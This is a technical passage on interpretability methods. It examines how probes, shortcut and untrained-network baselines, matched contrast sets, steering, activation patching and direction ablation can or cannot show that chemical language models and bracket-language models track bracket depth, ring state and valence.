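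Crude cues can still give accurate predictions on short strings. In paracetamol, guessing that the ring is open from the first digit onwards is right at 17 of the 18 tokens and wrong only at the last. A predictor that uses only the current token can get 13 right, because five of the six lower-case carbons appear while the ring is open. Always guessing that no ring is open is right at nine tokens.

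These cues make some published numbers hard to interpret. In the smaller SMolLM, Jindal and Ju's probe for ring state is already 79% accurate after the first pass. They report no baseline from token counts, the current token or an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of that accuracy comes from computation the model learned.

Remaining valence has an even simpler shortcut. When an atom first appears, it has used only its bond to an earlier atom, and SMILES writes any symbol for that bond immediately before the atom. An ordinary carbon then has three bonds left, or two if the previous token is a double bond. A nitrogen has two or one, and an oxygen one or none. The last two tokens are enough to determine remaining valence, except for aromatic atoms, where the answer depends on the valence table.

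If most of the valence labels that Varadi and colleagues used fall at the moment an atom appears, a predictor given two tokens might come close to their probe's 99.08%. The harder cases come later, once an atom has gained bonds the last two tokens don't show. Consider these two opening fragments:

| Fragment | Bonds left on the branching carbon | Can a double bond come next? |
|---|---|---|
| `C=CC(CCCC)` | 2 | yes |
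| `CCC(=CCCC)` | 1 | no |

Both have ten tokens, with the same count of each token and the same last four tokens. To get the valence right in both, a probe needs information about where the double bond was.

### Stack content and stack size

Jiang ran a test of this kind on Dyck-2, training two groups of models on the same strings. One group was trained to output the depth, which is the size of the stack, and the other to output the type of the innermost open bracket, which is the item on top of the stack. Jiang then probed both groups for the type of the innermost open bracket.

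The test uses only certain tokens, called query positions. Each is a closing bracket that leaves at least one bracket open, and the innermost of these must have opened at least eight tokens earlier. For example, the last token in each of these strings is a query position:

| String so far | Innermost open bracket | Correct closing bracket |
|---|---|---|
| `([()()()()` | square | `]` |
| `[(()()()()` | round | `)` |

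At the query positions, a probe given only the current token scored 0.496 and one given only the position scored 0.499, both close to chance (0.5). A probe given the token counts scored 0.755. Token counts are informative because subtracting closings from openings gives the number of open brackets of each type. If two square brackets and no round ones are open, the innermost must be square. If both types are open, the more common one is a reasonable guess.

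To remove this cue, Jiang built a contrast set matched on the full token counts and on the last four tokens. The pair above meets both conditions. A predictor that uses only the counts, the last four tokens or both must give the same answer for both strings, so it gets one right and one wrong. All of these baselines scored exactly 0.500 on the contrast set. Jiang split the strings into training and test sets before matching them, so matching could not leak test strings into training.

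The table shows the probes' balanced accuracy on the contrast set. Layer numbering starts at 0. The exact-depth and two-class-depth models both learned stack size.

| Trained to output | Model | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innermost bracket type | Transformer | 0.530 | 0.728 | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| Innermost bracket type | Mamba | 0.573 | 0.630 | 0.804 | 1.000 |
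| Exact depth | Transformer | 0.498 | 0.545 | 0.543 | 0.542 |
| Exact depth | Mamba | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.496 |
| Depth in two classes | Transformer | 0.500 | 0.547 | 0.560 | 0.572 |
| Depth in two classes | Mamba | 0.535 | 0.529 | 0.548 | 0.525 |

Layer 2 is the most informative because layer 3 feeds the output directly, so a model trained to output the bracket type is almost bound to have it there. At layer 2, the probe scores 0.961 on the transformer trained on bracket type and only 0.543 on the one trained on exact depth. The inputs, architecture and probe are the same, so the difference comes from what the models learned to output. The 0.961 is an average over four training runs with a standard deviation of 0.058, so its exact value is uncertain, but the gap between the two models is far larger than the standard deviation.

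Two controls support this reading. Bracket type has two possible answers and exact depth has 11, so Jiang also trained models on depth reduced to two classes. Probe scores on these models stayed low. A nonlinear probe also failed to find the missing information, scoring 0.525 at layer 2 of the two-class transformer, slightly below the linear probe.

A model can keep a distinction that its task doesn't require. When Jiang trained models on four bracket types merged into two groups, a probe could still recover the original four types with accuracy up to 0.591, compared with 0.251 by chance. In models with 1.4 billion parameters, the gap between the two kinds of training disappeared once Jiang compared them at equal task accuracy, so Jiang claims the gap only for the four-layer models.

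### A matched contrast set for rings

This design can't test ring state itself, because two strings with the same count of each ring digit always have the same rings open. The test needs a property that ring state leaves out, as depth leaves out the bracket type. One candidate is the atom where the ring opened, because the closing digit bonds the current atom to that atom.

The label could be whether that starting atom is nitrogen or carbon. These two strings, for 3-methylpiperidine and 2-methylpiperidine, form a matched pair:

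| String | Atom bonded by the closing digit |
|---|---|
| `N1CC(C)CCC1` | nitrogen |
| `C1NC(C)CCC1` | carbon |

Each string has 11 tokens, with the same counts and the same last four, and the ring opens nine tokens before it closes. However, a network could still solve the pair from neighbouring tokens, because N1 appears only in the first string. A stricter pair uses the digit 1 for two rings and asks about the second:

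| String | Atom bonded by the final digit |
|---|---|
| `CC1CCCC1CN1CC(C)CCC1` | nitrogen |
| `CN1CCCC1CC1CC(C)CCC1` | carbon |

These strings have the same length, token counts, last four tokens and counts of every pair of neighbouring tokens. To succeed on both, a probe needs information about which opening belongs to the ring that is closing.

To build the full set, the researcher would collect closing digits whose ring opened at least eight tokens earlier, assign whole molecules to training or test, and then match strings within each set. The count and last-four baselines should score exactly 50%, so their scores also provide a check on the matching.

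Storing a ring's starting atom can help a model predict the next token. Bonds between two oxygens, for instance, are rare in drug-like molecules, so the starting atom affects where the ring is likely to close. But a model could track which rings are open without storing their starting atoms, so a low probe score for the starting atom would be evidence only that the model doesn't store it.

### What an untrained network passes along

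A shortcut baseline covers only the cues the researcher thought of, while an untrained baseline also covers whatever the architecture and the token vectors provide. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making this comparison routine. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" brain regions with the standard analysis of the time. In the paper's parallel experiment, a probe trained on a language model with random weights predicted whether film reviews were positive better than chance.

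A probe's better-than-chance score can be weak evidence that a model has learned a feature, because probes can also beat chance on untrained networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features in the hidden states of three language models and in copies with random weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the random copies scored between 0.60 and 0.68 and the trained models between 0.76 and 0.84. The paper attributes the random copies' scores to similarities between the input vectors that random projections preserve.

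A random projection multiplies a vector by a matrix of random numbers. Suppose an untrained network turns the token counts c into a hidden state of roughly

h ≈ Rc

where R is random. If an edit to a molecule changes the counts by Δ, the hidden state shifts by RΔ. The shift is the same for every molecule with that edit, which makes it easy for a classifier to find. A result called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma adds that random projections to enough dimensions roughly preserve the distances between points, so different counts usually stay distinguishable.

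For a small model, the projection may lose nothing. SMolLM has a vocabulary of 50 tokens, and even its smaller version has 64-entry hidden states. A random 64 × 50 matrix almost always allows exact recovery of all 50 counts, so bracket depth would still be a linear function of the hidden state. A real untrained network also averages, normalizes and applies nonlinear steps, so the researcher has to measure how much of the count information survives.

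### Untrained networks on molecules

Sieben and Zimmermann (2026), in *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?*, tested this on encoders with 41.4 million parameters. Unlike SMolLM, an encoder reads the whole string at once, in both directions. Some of the encoders learned to fill in hidden SMILES tokens, and others learned to predict 217 descriptors, numerical properties that RDKit computes from a molecule's structure.

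For each of ten kinds of chemical edit, they made 1,000 pairs of molecules that differed only by that edit, such as replacing ordinary carbon with carbon-13. They represented each molecule as a single vector and trained XGBoost, a classifier built from many small decision trees, to tell originals from edited versions. They split the data so that no molecule appeared in both the training and test sets, even if it belonged to several pairs.

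The pretrained encoders could detect most of the edits, but no better than an untrained one. The untrained encoder even did better on stereochemistry, the arrangement of atoms in space, where reversing a centre can change one token from @ to @@. Pretraining had made the other encoders insensitive to that difference.

As the random-projection argument predicts, the untrained encoder failed when both molecules had the same tokens. Paracetamol has its OH group directly opposite the nitrogen on the ring, which chemists call the para position. Moving it one place along, to the meta position, gives a different molecule:

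| Molecule | SMILES |
|---|---|
| Para (paracetamol) | `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1` |
| Meta | `CC(=O)Nc1cccc(O)c1` |

With one token per character, the token counts are identical, so Δ is zero and the projected vector doesn't change. Edits like this are a much better test of what training added than edits that introduce a new token.

Training clearly helped in a second experiment. Sieben and Zimmermann used a linear model to predict the 217 descriptors from each encoder's vectors and measured R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain.

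| Encoder | Median R² over all descriptors | Median R² for functional-group descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on descriptors | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Trained to fill in tokens | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Untrained | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Random weights already give 0.34 (last row), so only 0.25 of the 0.59 came from training the encoder to fill in tokens in SMILES. The 0.82 is less surprising, since that encoder had trained on the same descriptors.

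The two experiments are compatible because a vector can change whenever a molecule changes without making the molecule's properties easy to read. The encoders may also distinguish more than XGBoost could find. Each split in its decision trees uses one entry of the vector, and Sieben and Zimmermann note that this can put trees at a disadvantage when an edit is spread over many entries. Because each vector covers a whole molecule, the study does not measure whether a model tracks depth or ring state from token to token.

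In *Probing Chemical Language Models*, Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026) trained linear probes for 78 molecular substructures on eight pretrained encoders and six randomly initialized ones. There were fewer untrained encoders because three of the pretrained ones shared an architecture and needed only one counterpart. Each probe predicted whether a substructure was present from the vector of a special token that summarizes the input string. They cite an earlier finding that untrained models already represent rings.

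Ring structures were easy to read from the first layer of the untrained encoders. For aromatic and aliphatic rings, these encoders did about as well as the pretrained ones or better. Karnysheva and colleagues suggest that the lower-case letters explain the result for aromatic rings. Detecting a ring of any kind is similarly easy because the string will contain a ring digit. Neither cue shows whether a ring is open at a particular token.

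Pretraining helped more with other groups, including carboxylic acids, amides and ketones. This fits the counting explanation. A carboxylic acid, as in CCC(=O)O, and an ester, as in CC(=O)OC, can have the same tokens, so a probe needs the order of the tokens to tell them apart. But pretraining made some structures, including the small aromatic rings furan and thiophene, harder to read in every model.

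Training can discard information as well as add it, as the stereochemistry result also shows. If a probe is equally accurate on the trained and untrained networks, the trained one may still have computed the property itself, but the probe provides no evidence that it did.

Random weights also differ from trained weights in scale, which can affect a probe or prediction model. To allow for this, Sieben and Zimmermann drew new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. On a dataset of quantum-chemical energies, these random weights reproduced 96% of the benefit of pretraining on SMILES. On a search for HIV-active molecules, they reproduced only 24%, while pretraining on English Wikipedia reproduced about 70%.

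They also pretrained encoders on SMILES strings with shuffled tokens. These encoders would be a useful extra baseline for grammar, because their training data had realistic token counts but no correctly ordered strings.

### Baselines for depth, ring state and valence

A probe result for any of the three properties needs several baselines that use the same labels, data split and scoring. The table lists what clearly beating each one can rule out.

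| Baseline | Explanation it can rule out | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | Uneven labels | All three |
| Position | Typical layout of the strings | Depth and ring state |
| Current token and last few tokens | Local patterns | Remaining valence |
| Token counts, with a linear predictor | Simple counting | Ring state and valence, since it gives depth exactly |
| Untrained network, same layer and probe | Information passed on by the architecture and token vectors | All three |
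| Contrast set matched on counts and recent tokens | The matched cues, alone or combined | Bracket type, a ring's starting atom, valence after a branch |

Jiang's bracket counts in Python code are skewed, and probes on two pretrained models were already 85.9% and 81.6% accurate at the input layer. Comparing these scores with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label would help interpret them.

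No probe can beat a count baseline on depth, or on ring state if the baseline may check whether each digit's count is odd or even. For those two properties, the gap between the trained and untrained networks is more informative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests resetting a single block of a trained model to random weights, or probing partly trained versions. Resetting one block would help test whether a probe's ability to read depth depends on what that block learned, and probing partly trained versions would show when in training depth became readable.

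## What a peak in probe accuracy says about where structure is computed

If training has made a property readable, some part of the model must compute it. Researchers often use probes to find that part, concluding that the model computes the property in the layer where probe accuracy is highest.

The valence probes of Varadi and colleagues show why it is risky to infer where structure is computed from where probe accuracy peaks. Accuracy peaks at layer 3, but only 0.12 points above layer 2. The largest gain, almost 16 points, comes at layer 1. If the gains track computation at all, most of it happens two layers before the peak.

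Probe accuracy can peak after the layer that computes a property, because each transformer layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it. If layer 1 computes the ring state, the result is still there at layer 3 unless a later layer overwrites it. The layers in between may also make the result easier for a linear probe to read, for instance by turning a nonlinear form into a linear one, as Jiang's Mamba model appears to do with bracket depth. Later layers can also remove a property, which moves the peak earlier.

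### An earlier claim about processing order

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used probes to argue that BERT, an encoder for English text, analyzes language in the same order as a traditional language-processing pipeline. Parts of speech came first, then phrases and grammatical dependencies, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

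They avoided relying on the best single layer, because information may be spread over several layers and later ones may drop it. Instead, they gave each probe a weighted mix of all layers from 0 up to ℓ and measured how much each new layer helped:

Δ_ℓ = score(layers 0 to ℓ) − score(layers 0 to ℓ − 1)

They then averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by its gain:

expected layer = Σ ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

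where ℓ runs from 1 to the last layer. As a made-up example, suppose the scores for layers 0 to 3 are 60, 80, 90 and 92. The gains are 20, 10 and 2, so the expected layer is 46/32, or about 1.4, although the highest score is at layer 3.

This measure is better than a peak, but shortcuts affect it too. In the 24-layer BERT, the largest gains for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, which Tenney and colleagues attribute to examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. The order also held only on average. In a sentence about a player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, then as an organization once they had identified its role in the sentence. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the evidence and found no conclusive support for such a separation by layer.

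### SMolLM's probes, pass by pass

Each layer in BERT has its own weights, so two layers may give different probe results because they sit at different depths or because their weights differ. SMolLM removes this confound by applying the same block eight times, so any difference between passes must come from the hidden states that enter the block.

Jindal and Ju trained linear probes for bracket depth and ring state after each pass. The table gives the highest accuracy and the pass where it occurred.

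| Property | SMolLM size | Highest accuracy | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 53,000 parameters | 98.6% | 4 |
| Bracket depth | 206,000 parameters | 99.5% | 2 |
| Ring state | 53,000 parameters | 97.6% | 6 |
| Ring state | 206,000 parameters | 98.0% | 5 |

In both models, probe accuracy peaks earlier for depth than for ring state, which Jindal and Ju take as evidence that the block processes brackets before rings. The exact passes are less certain, because each peak comes from a single training run and a second table in the paper lists the larger model's ring-state peak at pass 4. Jindal and Ju treat shifts of one pass as noise. The peaks for depth and ring state are two or three passes apart, but depth accuracy levels off only one or two passes before ring-state accuracy does.

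The order in which depth and ring state appear could also come from the probe, since a linear probe can get depth, but not ring state, from token counts. Even if a model computed both at the same pass, a linear probe might well detect depth first. Running the same probes on a SMolLM with random weights would show how much of the order comes from this difference.

A block with shared weights can do different jobs on different passes. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained a two-layer block, applied eight times, to find the node eight steps along a path in a graph, supervising only the final answer. When they decoded an answer after each pass, the decoded node advanced mostly one step per pass on one path and mostly two on another.

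In a second experiment, on a model with six loops, they froze the block and trained linear maps to alter the hidden states before one extra loop. With one map, the block moved one step along the path in 99.6% of cases, and with another it moved two steps in 98.2%.

A pass number therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed step in the computation. SMolLM might match the brackets in a simple string at pass 1 and those in a deeply nested string at pass 3. Averaging probe accuracy over all strings would hide this difference. Plotting accuracy separately for shallow and deep strings would be an easy way to check.

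In the larger SMolLM, the hidden states after two late passes, 7 and 8, have a cosine similarity of 0.995, where 1 means they point in the same direction. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that larger looped models often approach a similar fixed point, where another loop changes almost nothing. Probes on two such passes receive nearly the same vectors, so it matters little which one scores higher.

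### Errors in the generated molecules

Jindal and Ju also looked for an order in the model's output. They generated molecules and sorted the invalid strings into bracket, ring and valence errors, putting the few that remained under "other". For the first comparison, they trained separate 206,000-parameter models with different numbers of passes.

| Passes in the model | Valid | Bracket errors | Ring errors | Valence errors |
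|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.0% | 23.0% | 12.8% | 31.0% |
| 2 | 90.5% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 6.2% |
| 4 | 97.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 98.6% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

They conclude that the block resolves brackets by pass 2, rings by pass 4 and valence by pass 8. But the second pass alone removes 94% of the bracket errors, 85% of the ring errors and 80% of the valence errors. Later passes remove far fewer errors. Valence errors fall from 2.0% at four passes to 1.0% at eight, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.3 points across three training runs.

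These are also different models, each trained to finish its work by its own last pass, so we can't infer from a two-pass model when an eight-pass model does the same work.

The second comparison avoids this by using a single eight-pass model. Jindal and Ju fed the hidden states after each pass straight to the output layer, which turns them into probabilities for the next token. They generated 500 strings this way for each pass. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, give the ring error rate among strings without a bracket error and the valence error rate among strings with neither a bracket nor a ring error.

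| Pass | Valid | Bracket errors | Ring errors | Valence errors | Ring errors, brackets correct | Valence errors, brackets and rings correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 32.4% | 50.4% | 12.6% | 75% | 73% |
| 2 | 14.6% | 10.0% | 52.6% | 22.4% | 58% | 60% |
| 3 | 39.2% | 4.4% | 29.0% | 27.0% | 30% | 41% |
| 4 | 72.4% | 1.6% | 9.2% | 16.6% | 9% | 19% |
| 5 | 88.0% | 0.2% | 4.4% | 7.4% | 4% | 8% |
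| 6 | 95.4% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1% | 3% |
| 7 | 96.2% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 1% | 2% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1% | 2% |

Validity is very low at first, partly because training fitted the output layer to pass 8, so it may decode earlier hidden states incorrectly. Errors still fall in the order brackets, rings, valence. Bracket errors drop below 5% at pass 3, ring errors at pass 5 and valence errors at pass 6. The passes depend on the threshold (3, 4 and 5 at 10%; 4, 6 and 8 at 2%), but the order is the same at all three thresholds.

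Valence errors more than double over the first three passes, from 12.6% to 27.0%. The model is probably not getting worse at valence, because each invalid string gets only one error class and a bracket error can hide a valence error. In `CC(C)(C)(C)C(C`, for example, the second carbon has five bonds and the last bracket never closes. If the checks run in the order brackets, rings, valence, as Jindal and Ju's description suggests, this string counts only as a bracket error. Once the model closes its brackets, such a string counts as a valence error instead.

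The last two columns largely correct for this, if the checks run in that order. Ring and valence errors are about equally common after passes 1 and 2, then ring errors fall faster. So the model seems to improve at both together, with rings somewhat ahead from pass 3, rather than finishing rings before starting on valence. The early valence rates are rough because only 86 of the 500 strings from pass 1 had correct brackets and rings, and those may have been unusually simple.

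The evidence that brackets come first is stronger than the evidence that valence comes last. Bracket errors fall early in both tables, the depth probe peaks early, and disabling one attention head at pass 1 raises bracket errors specifically. Jindal and Ju report no probe for valence, so its place at the end rests on the error counts. Their sparse autoencoders tracked atom identity, which doesn't determine how many bonds an atom has left. In Varadi and colleagues' model, valence was already easy to read at the second layer, although the probe may have relied on the last two tokens.

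Probe accuracy is also measured per token, while error rates are measured per generated molecule. The ZINC-250K strings average about 38 tokens, so a ring-state probe with 98.0% accuracy makes about three mistakes in every four strings. Even if the mistakes came in runs of ten, about 8% of strings would contain some. Yet only 1.4% of the strings generated after pass 8 have a ring error. The model may store ring state in a form that a linear probe recovers imperfectly, or the probe's mistakes may occur at tokens where ring state hardly affects the output.

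### Ties between layers

When a probe reaches its maximum accuracy at several layers, the choice of best layer is arbitrary. On Dyck-2, probe accuracy was exactly 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers in every four-layer architecture that Jiang trained. For Mamba, the software picked layer 2 in two training runs and layer 3 in the other two.

This choice affected a later ablation experiment, in which Jiang removed the probe's direction from the model while it ran and measured the change in its output. The removal reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 12% to 14% at layer 2 but did not reduce it at layer 3. The real difference was between layers, but averaging over the four runs made the models appear to differ greatly.

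Jiang takes the shallowest layer whose accuracy is within 0.5 points of the maximum. For the valence probes of Varadi and colleagues, this rule gives layer 2 instead of layer 3. The margin is a convention, and a margin of two points would give layer 1. But the rule is meant to find the layer where a property first becomes about as readable as it will get, which is closer to what researchers usually want to know. SMolLM's peaks would be easier to interpret if the passes had been chosen with the same rule.

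### The most readable layer and the most sensitive one

Jiang then fine-tuned larger pretrained models to output bracket depth on Dyck-2 and compared probing and ablation at every layer. Layer numbers start at 0. Each drop is the share of above-chance accuracy that the model loses when the probe's direction is removed.

| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Drop at that layer | Layer with the largest drop | Largest drop |
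|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

Removing one direction can leave other copies of the property in place, so these drops measure how sensitive the model is to that direction, not whether it depends on the property. Even so, in all three models, the layer most sensitive to the removal comes before the layer where probe accuracy peaks.

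Part of the gap in Pythia-160M may be another effect of ties. Its probes are close to their maximum from layer 6 onward, and the 0.5-point rule picks a layer between 6 and 10, depending on the training run. That range includes layer 7, where ablation does the most damage. In Mamba-130M, the rule picks layers 20 to 23, all after the ablation peak at 19. The contrast is clearest in Mamba, where the drop from ablation shrinks from 46.3% to 0.7% between layers 19 and 23 while probe accuracy climbs to 99.0%. The largest drops vary a lot, with standard deviations of about 19 to 23 points over four runs.

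Probe accuracy can also peak well before the layers where changing the hidden state has a large effect on the last layer. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied how Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer chat model, represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. A probe for four levels of expertise reached its highest accuracy, 79%, at layer 8 and fell to near chance by layer 40. They then took two dialogues that differed in one speaker's expertise and added the difference between their hidden states at one layer. On a scale where 1 means the change carried through fully to the last layer, the effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36.

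Some of that rise is expected, since a change made near the end has fewer layers in which to fade. The study also covers only one model and 28 synthetic dialogues. But a similar mismatch appears in image models trained to count objects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that some hidden states in the middle layers could change the predicted count even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from hidden states that no longer affected the prediction.

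### Probing one vector and changing another

Comparing probing with ablation makes sense only if both act on the same vector. Software can easily break this condition without producing an error.

In the Mamba implementation that Jiang used, each block returns its own output and, separately, the running total from before that output is added. The hidden state after the block is their sum, so a researcher who saves only the running total is probing one block too early. The resulting error is about 31% of the true hidden state's size in the middle of the model and over 90% at either end. An earlier version of Jiang's analysis made this kind of mistake and suggested that pretrained Mamba had no layer sensitive to ablation. With the correct vector, layer 19 was the most sensitive in the table above.

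For Pythia, the standard software returns the hidden state before each block, plus one more after the final normalization, so the last entry is not the raw output of the last block, which is what an ablation there would change. Comparing Pythia and Mamba by index also puts the layers off by one, because Pythia's list records states before each block and Mamba's records them after. SMolLM's code numbers its passes from 0 to 7, while the paper numbers them from 1 to 8. When the claimed gap between two peaks is only one or two passes, an indexing mistake could create it or remove it.

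Jiang avoids the problem by reading and changing the hidden state with the same code. A simple test is to save a hidden state, put it back unchanged and confirm that the output stays the same. This test won't catch a wrong layer number, so the researcher should also copy the last layer's hidden state at one token from one input to another. The second input's output at that token should then match the first's exactly.

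### Locating a step by copying hidden states

Activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another, can locate a computation more directly than a probe can. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) used it on two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer, trained on Dyck strings with many bracket types. To predict a closing bracket, these models need the type of the innermost open bracket.

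Sharma and colleagues ran a model on a corrupted string and replaced its hidden state at the closing-bracket position with the one from the intact string. They repeated this at successive points in the computation. Replacing the state before the second layer's attention step restored essentially none of the correct predictions, while replacing it after that step restored all of them. The information needed for the answer must therefore reach that position during the second layer's attention step. The first layer may still contribute, for example by helping attention select the right bracket.

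The same method would work on SMolLM. The fragments `CC1CCCC` and `CCCCCCC` both have seven tokens, but only the second can end there, because the first has an open ring. A researcher could copy the last token's hidden state from the second fragment into the first after each pass and measure the probability that the string ends. If that probability stays low after an early copy and jumps after a later one, information about the ring enters the last token's hidden state during the passes in between.

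## Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads

Copying a whole hidden state from one string into another copies the property the probe reads along with everything else in the state, including the current token and its position. If the output changes, any of these could be the cause. To test a single property, the researcher has to change only that property, either by shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction or by removing that direction from the state.

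### Steering along the valence direction

Varadi and colleagues took a valence direction ŵ from their layer-3 probe and added a multiple of it to the hidden state wherever the model was about to choose a bond:

h′ = h + αŵ

This kind of intervention is called steering. A positive α should make the model act as if the atom had more bonds left, which would favor double and triple bonds. The table gives the average change in the logits, the scores that the softmax turns into next-token probabilities.

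| α | Single bond | Double bond | Triple bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +0.033 | −0.019 | −0.053 |
| −1 | +0.014 | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| 1 | −0.009 | +0.009 | +0.022 |
| 2 | −0.007 | +0.017 | +0.047 |

All the shifts have the predicted sign, but they are tiny. At α = 2, the triple-bond logit rises by 0.054 relative to the single-bond logit, which multiplies the odds of a triple bond over a single one by about 1.06. If a single bond was 100 times as likely as a triple bond before, it is still about 95 times as likely.

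Varadi and colleagues report that few decisions flipped, and suggest that the model can keep its strings valid even when its hidden state is perturbed. A perturbation this weak would flip few decisions in almost any model, so this result is poor evidence of robustness.

The experiment supports the modest claim that bond predictions respond to this direction in a chemically sensible way. It doesn't establish that the model uses remaining valence to predict bonds. In valid strings, only atoms with at least two bonds left can come before a double bond, so the probe's direction may partly overlap with the model's next-token prediction. Varadi and colleagues also report no comparison with random directions of the same length.

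A harder test could use the earlier fragments `C=CC(CCCC)` and `CCC(=CCCC)`, where only the first allows a double bond next. If the model uses valence, pushing the second fragment's hidden state far enough towards two remaining bonds should make a double bond likely.

### Removing one direction

The usual form of ablation projects the probe's direction out of the hidden state:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

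where ŵ has length 1. In the earlier made-up model with direction (0.6, 0.8), the hidden state (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with the direction is now zero, as it is for every other token, so the original probe has nothing left to read.

Researchers often take a large fall in the model's accuracy after an ablation as evidence that the model needs the property, and no fall as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang argues that neither conclusion follows, because the property is usually still present after the ablation.

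Suppose y is 1 when a bracket is open and 0 otherwise, and the model stores it twice, in the hidden state h = (y, y). A probe that reads the first entry has the direction (1, 0), and removing this direction leaves (0, y). The old probe then fails, but a new probe trained on the ablated hidden states can read y from the second entry. If the model's later layers read only the first entry, the output no longer depends on y, even though y is still available. But the output stays the same if they read only the second entry, even though the model uses y.

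A probe with an L2 penalty would give two identical entries equal weight, and removing its direction would erase both. But removal can fail when the copies differ in scale. If h = (y, 2y) and the researcher standardizes the entries before fitting the probe, the probe's direction in the original hidden state is (2, 1)/√5. Removing that direction leaves (−0.6y, 1.2y), and a new probe can still read y.

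Jiang ran this refit check on 60 models, covering three tasks, five architectures and four training runs of each combination. The tasks were Dyck-2 depth, parity (whether a string has had an odd or even number of 1s so far) and composing permutations of three objects. In 58 of the 60 models, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. For the Dyck-2 transformer's first layer, accuracy was 1.000 before and after. New probes also regained accuracy when Jiang removed every direction the original probe used, not just one.

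Removing the single direction still reduced the Dyck-2 models' accuracy by close to a third. Removing random directions along which the hidden states varied about as much reduced it by at most 0.4%, so the damage was specific to the probe's direction. But depth was still fully readable after the removal, so the drop can't show whether the models needed depth.

A drop near zero can be just as misleading. In Mamba-130M, removing a single direction at layer 22 barely reduced performance on Dyck-2. But Jiang restored 98.4% of the difference in the output by copying the whole hidden state at one position from another string. This suggests that the hidden state held nearly all the information needed to produce the output, although no single direction was essential.

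Some drops near zero come from converting between standardized and original entries. Dividing each weight by σ increases the relative weight of entries that hardly vary. For Mamba-130M on parity, the hidden states varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one, so removing it barely changed them. Jiang disregards single-direction results unless the variation along the probe's direction is at least three times the variation along a random one.

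The refit check takes one extra probe, and a researcher should run it before interpreting any ablation result.

### Removing everything a linear probe can read

If one direction is not enough, the researcher can keep going. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues proposed a procedure for this in 2020, called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a probe on the hidden states and take its direction.
2. Project that direction out of every hidden state.
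3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a new probe does no better than chance.

This gives k directions. After making them perpendicular to one another, with length 1, the researcher removes them all while the model runs:

h′ = h − Σ_j (h · w_j) w_j

In 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied this erasure to test whether a model uses a property, and called the method amnesic probing. It erases the property from the hidden state and then measures the change in the model's own behavior.

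Removing many directions can damage the model regardless of what they represent, so Jiang also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives the results for Dyck-2, with each drop again measured as a share of above-chance accuracy.

All the models have a width of 128. Mamba-2 is a later version of Mamba, and LSTM and GRU are older recurrent designs. Jiang removed the directions at the first layer where a probe could read depth well.

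| Model | 32 probe directions | 32 random directions | 100 probe directions | 100 random directions | New probe's accuracy after removing 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Mamba | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| LSTM | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| GRU | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

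The transformer loses 83% of its above-chance accuracy when 32 directions are removed, compared with 4% when random directions are removed. The two Mamba models show a similarly clear gap. The evidence is weaker for the LSTM and GRU because removing random directions also lowers their accuracy considerably.

Removing 100 directions makes the comparison hard to interpret for any of the models. On average, k random directions hold k/d of the squared length of a hidden state of width d. At a width of 128, removing 32 directions therefore takes away about a quarter of the squared length, and removing 100 takes away 78%. Few models could work with what is left, whatever the removed directions represented.

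This limits the method for small models. In the smaller SMolLM, 32 directions would be half the width, compared with 6% in the transformer of Varadi and colleagues, which has a width of 512.

Jiang never fully erased depth on Dyck-2. Even with 100 directions removed, a new probe on the transformer scored 0.31, while guessing among 11 equally common depths would score 0.09. Much of the remaining score may come from position rather than brackets, since predicting depth from position alone scores 0.24. Still, the result of removing 32 directions is best read as evidence that the transformer depends on those directions, not as a measure of how it performs without any depth information.

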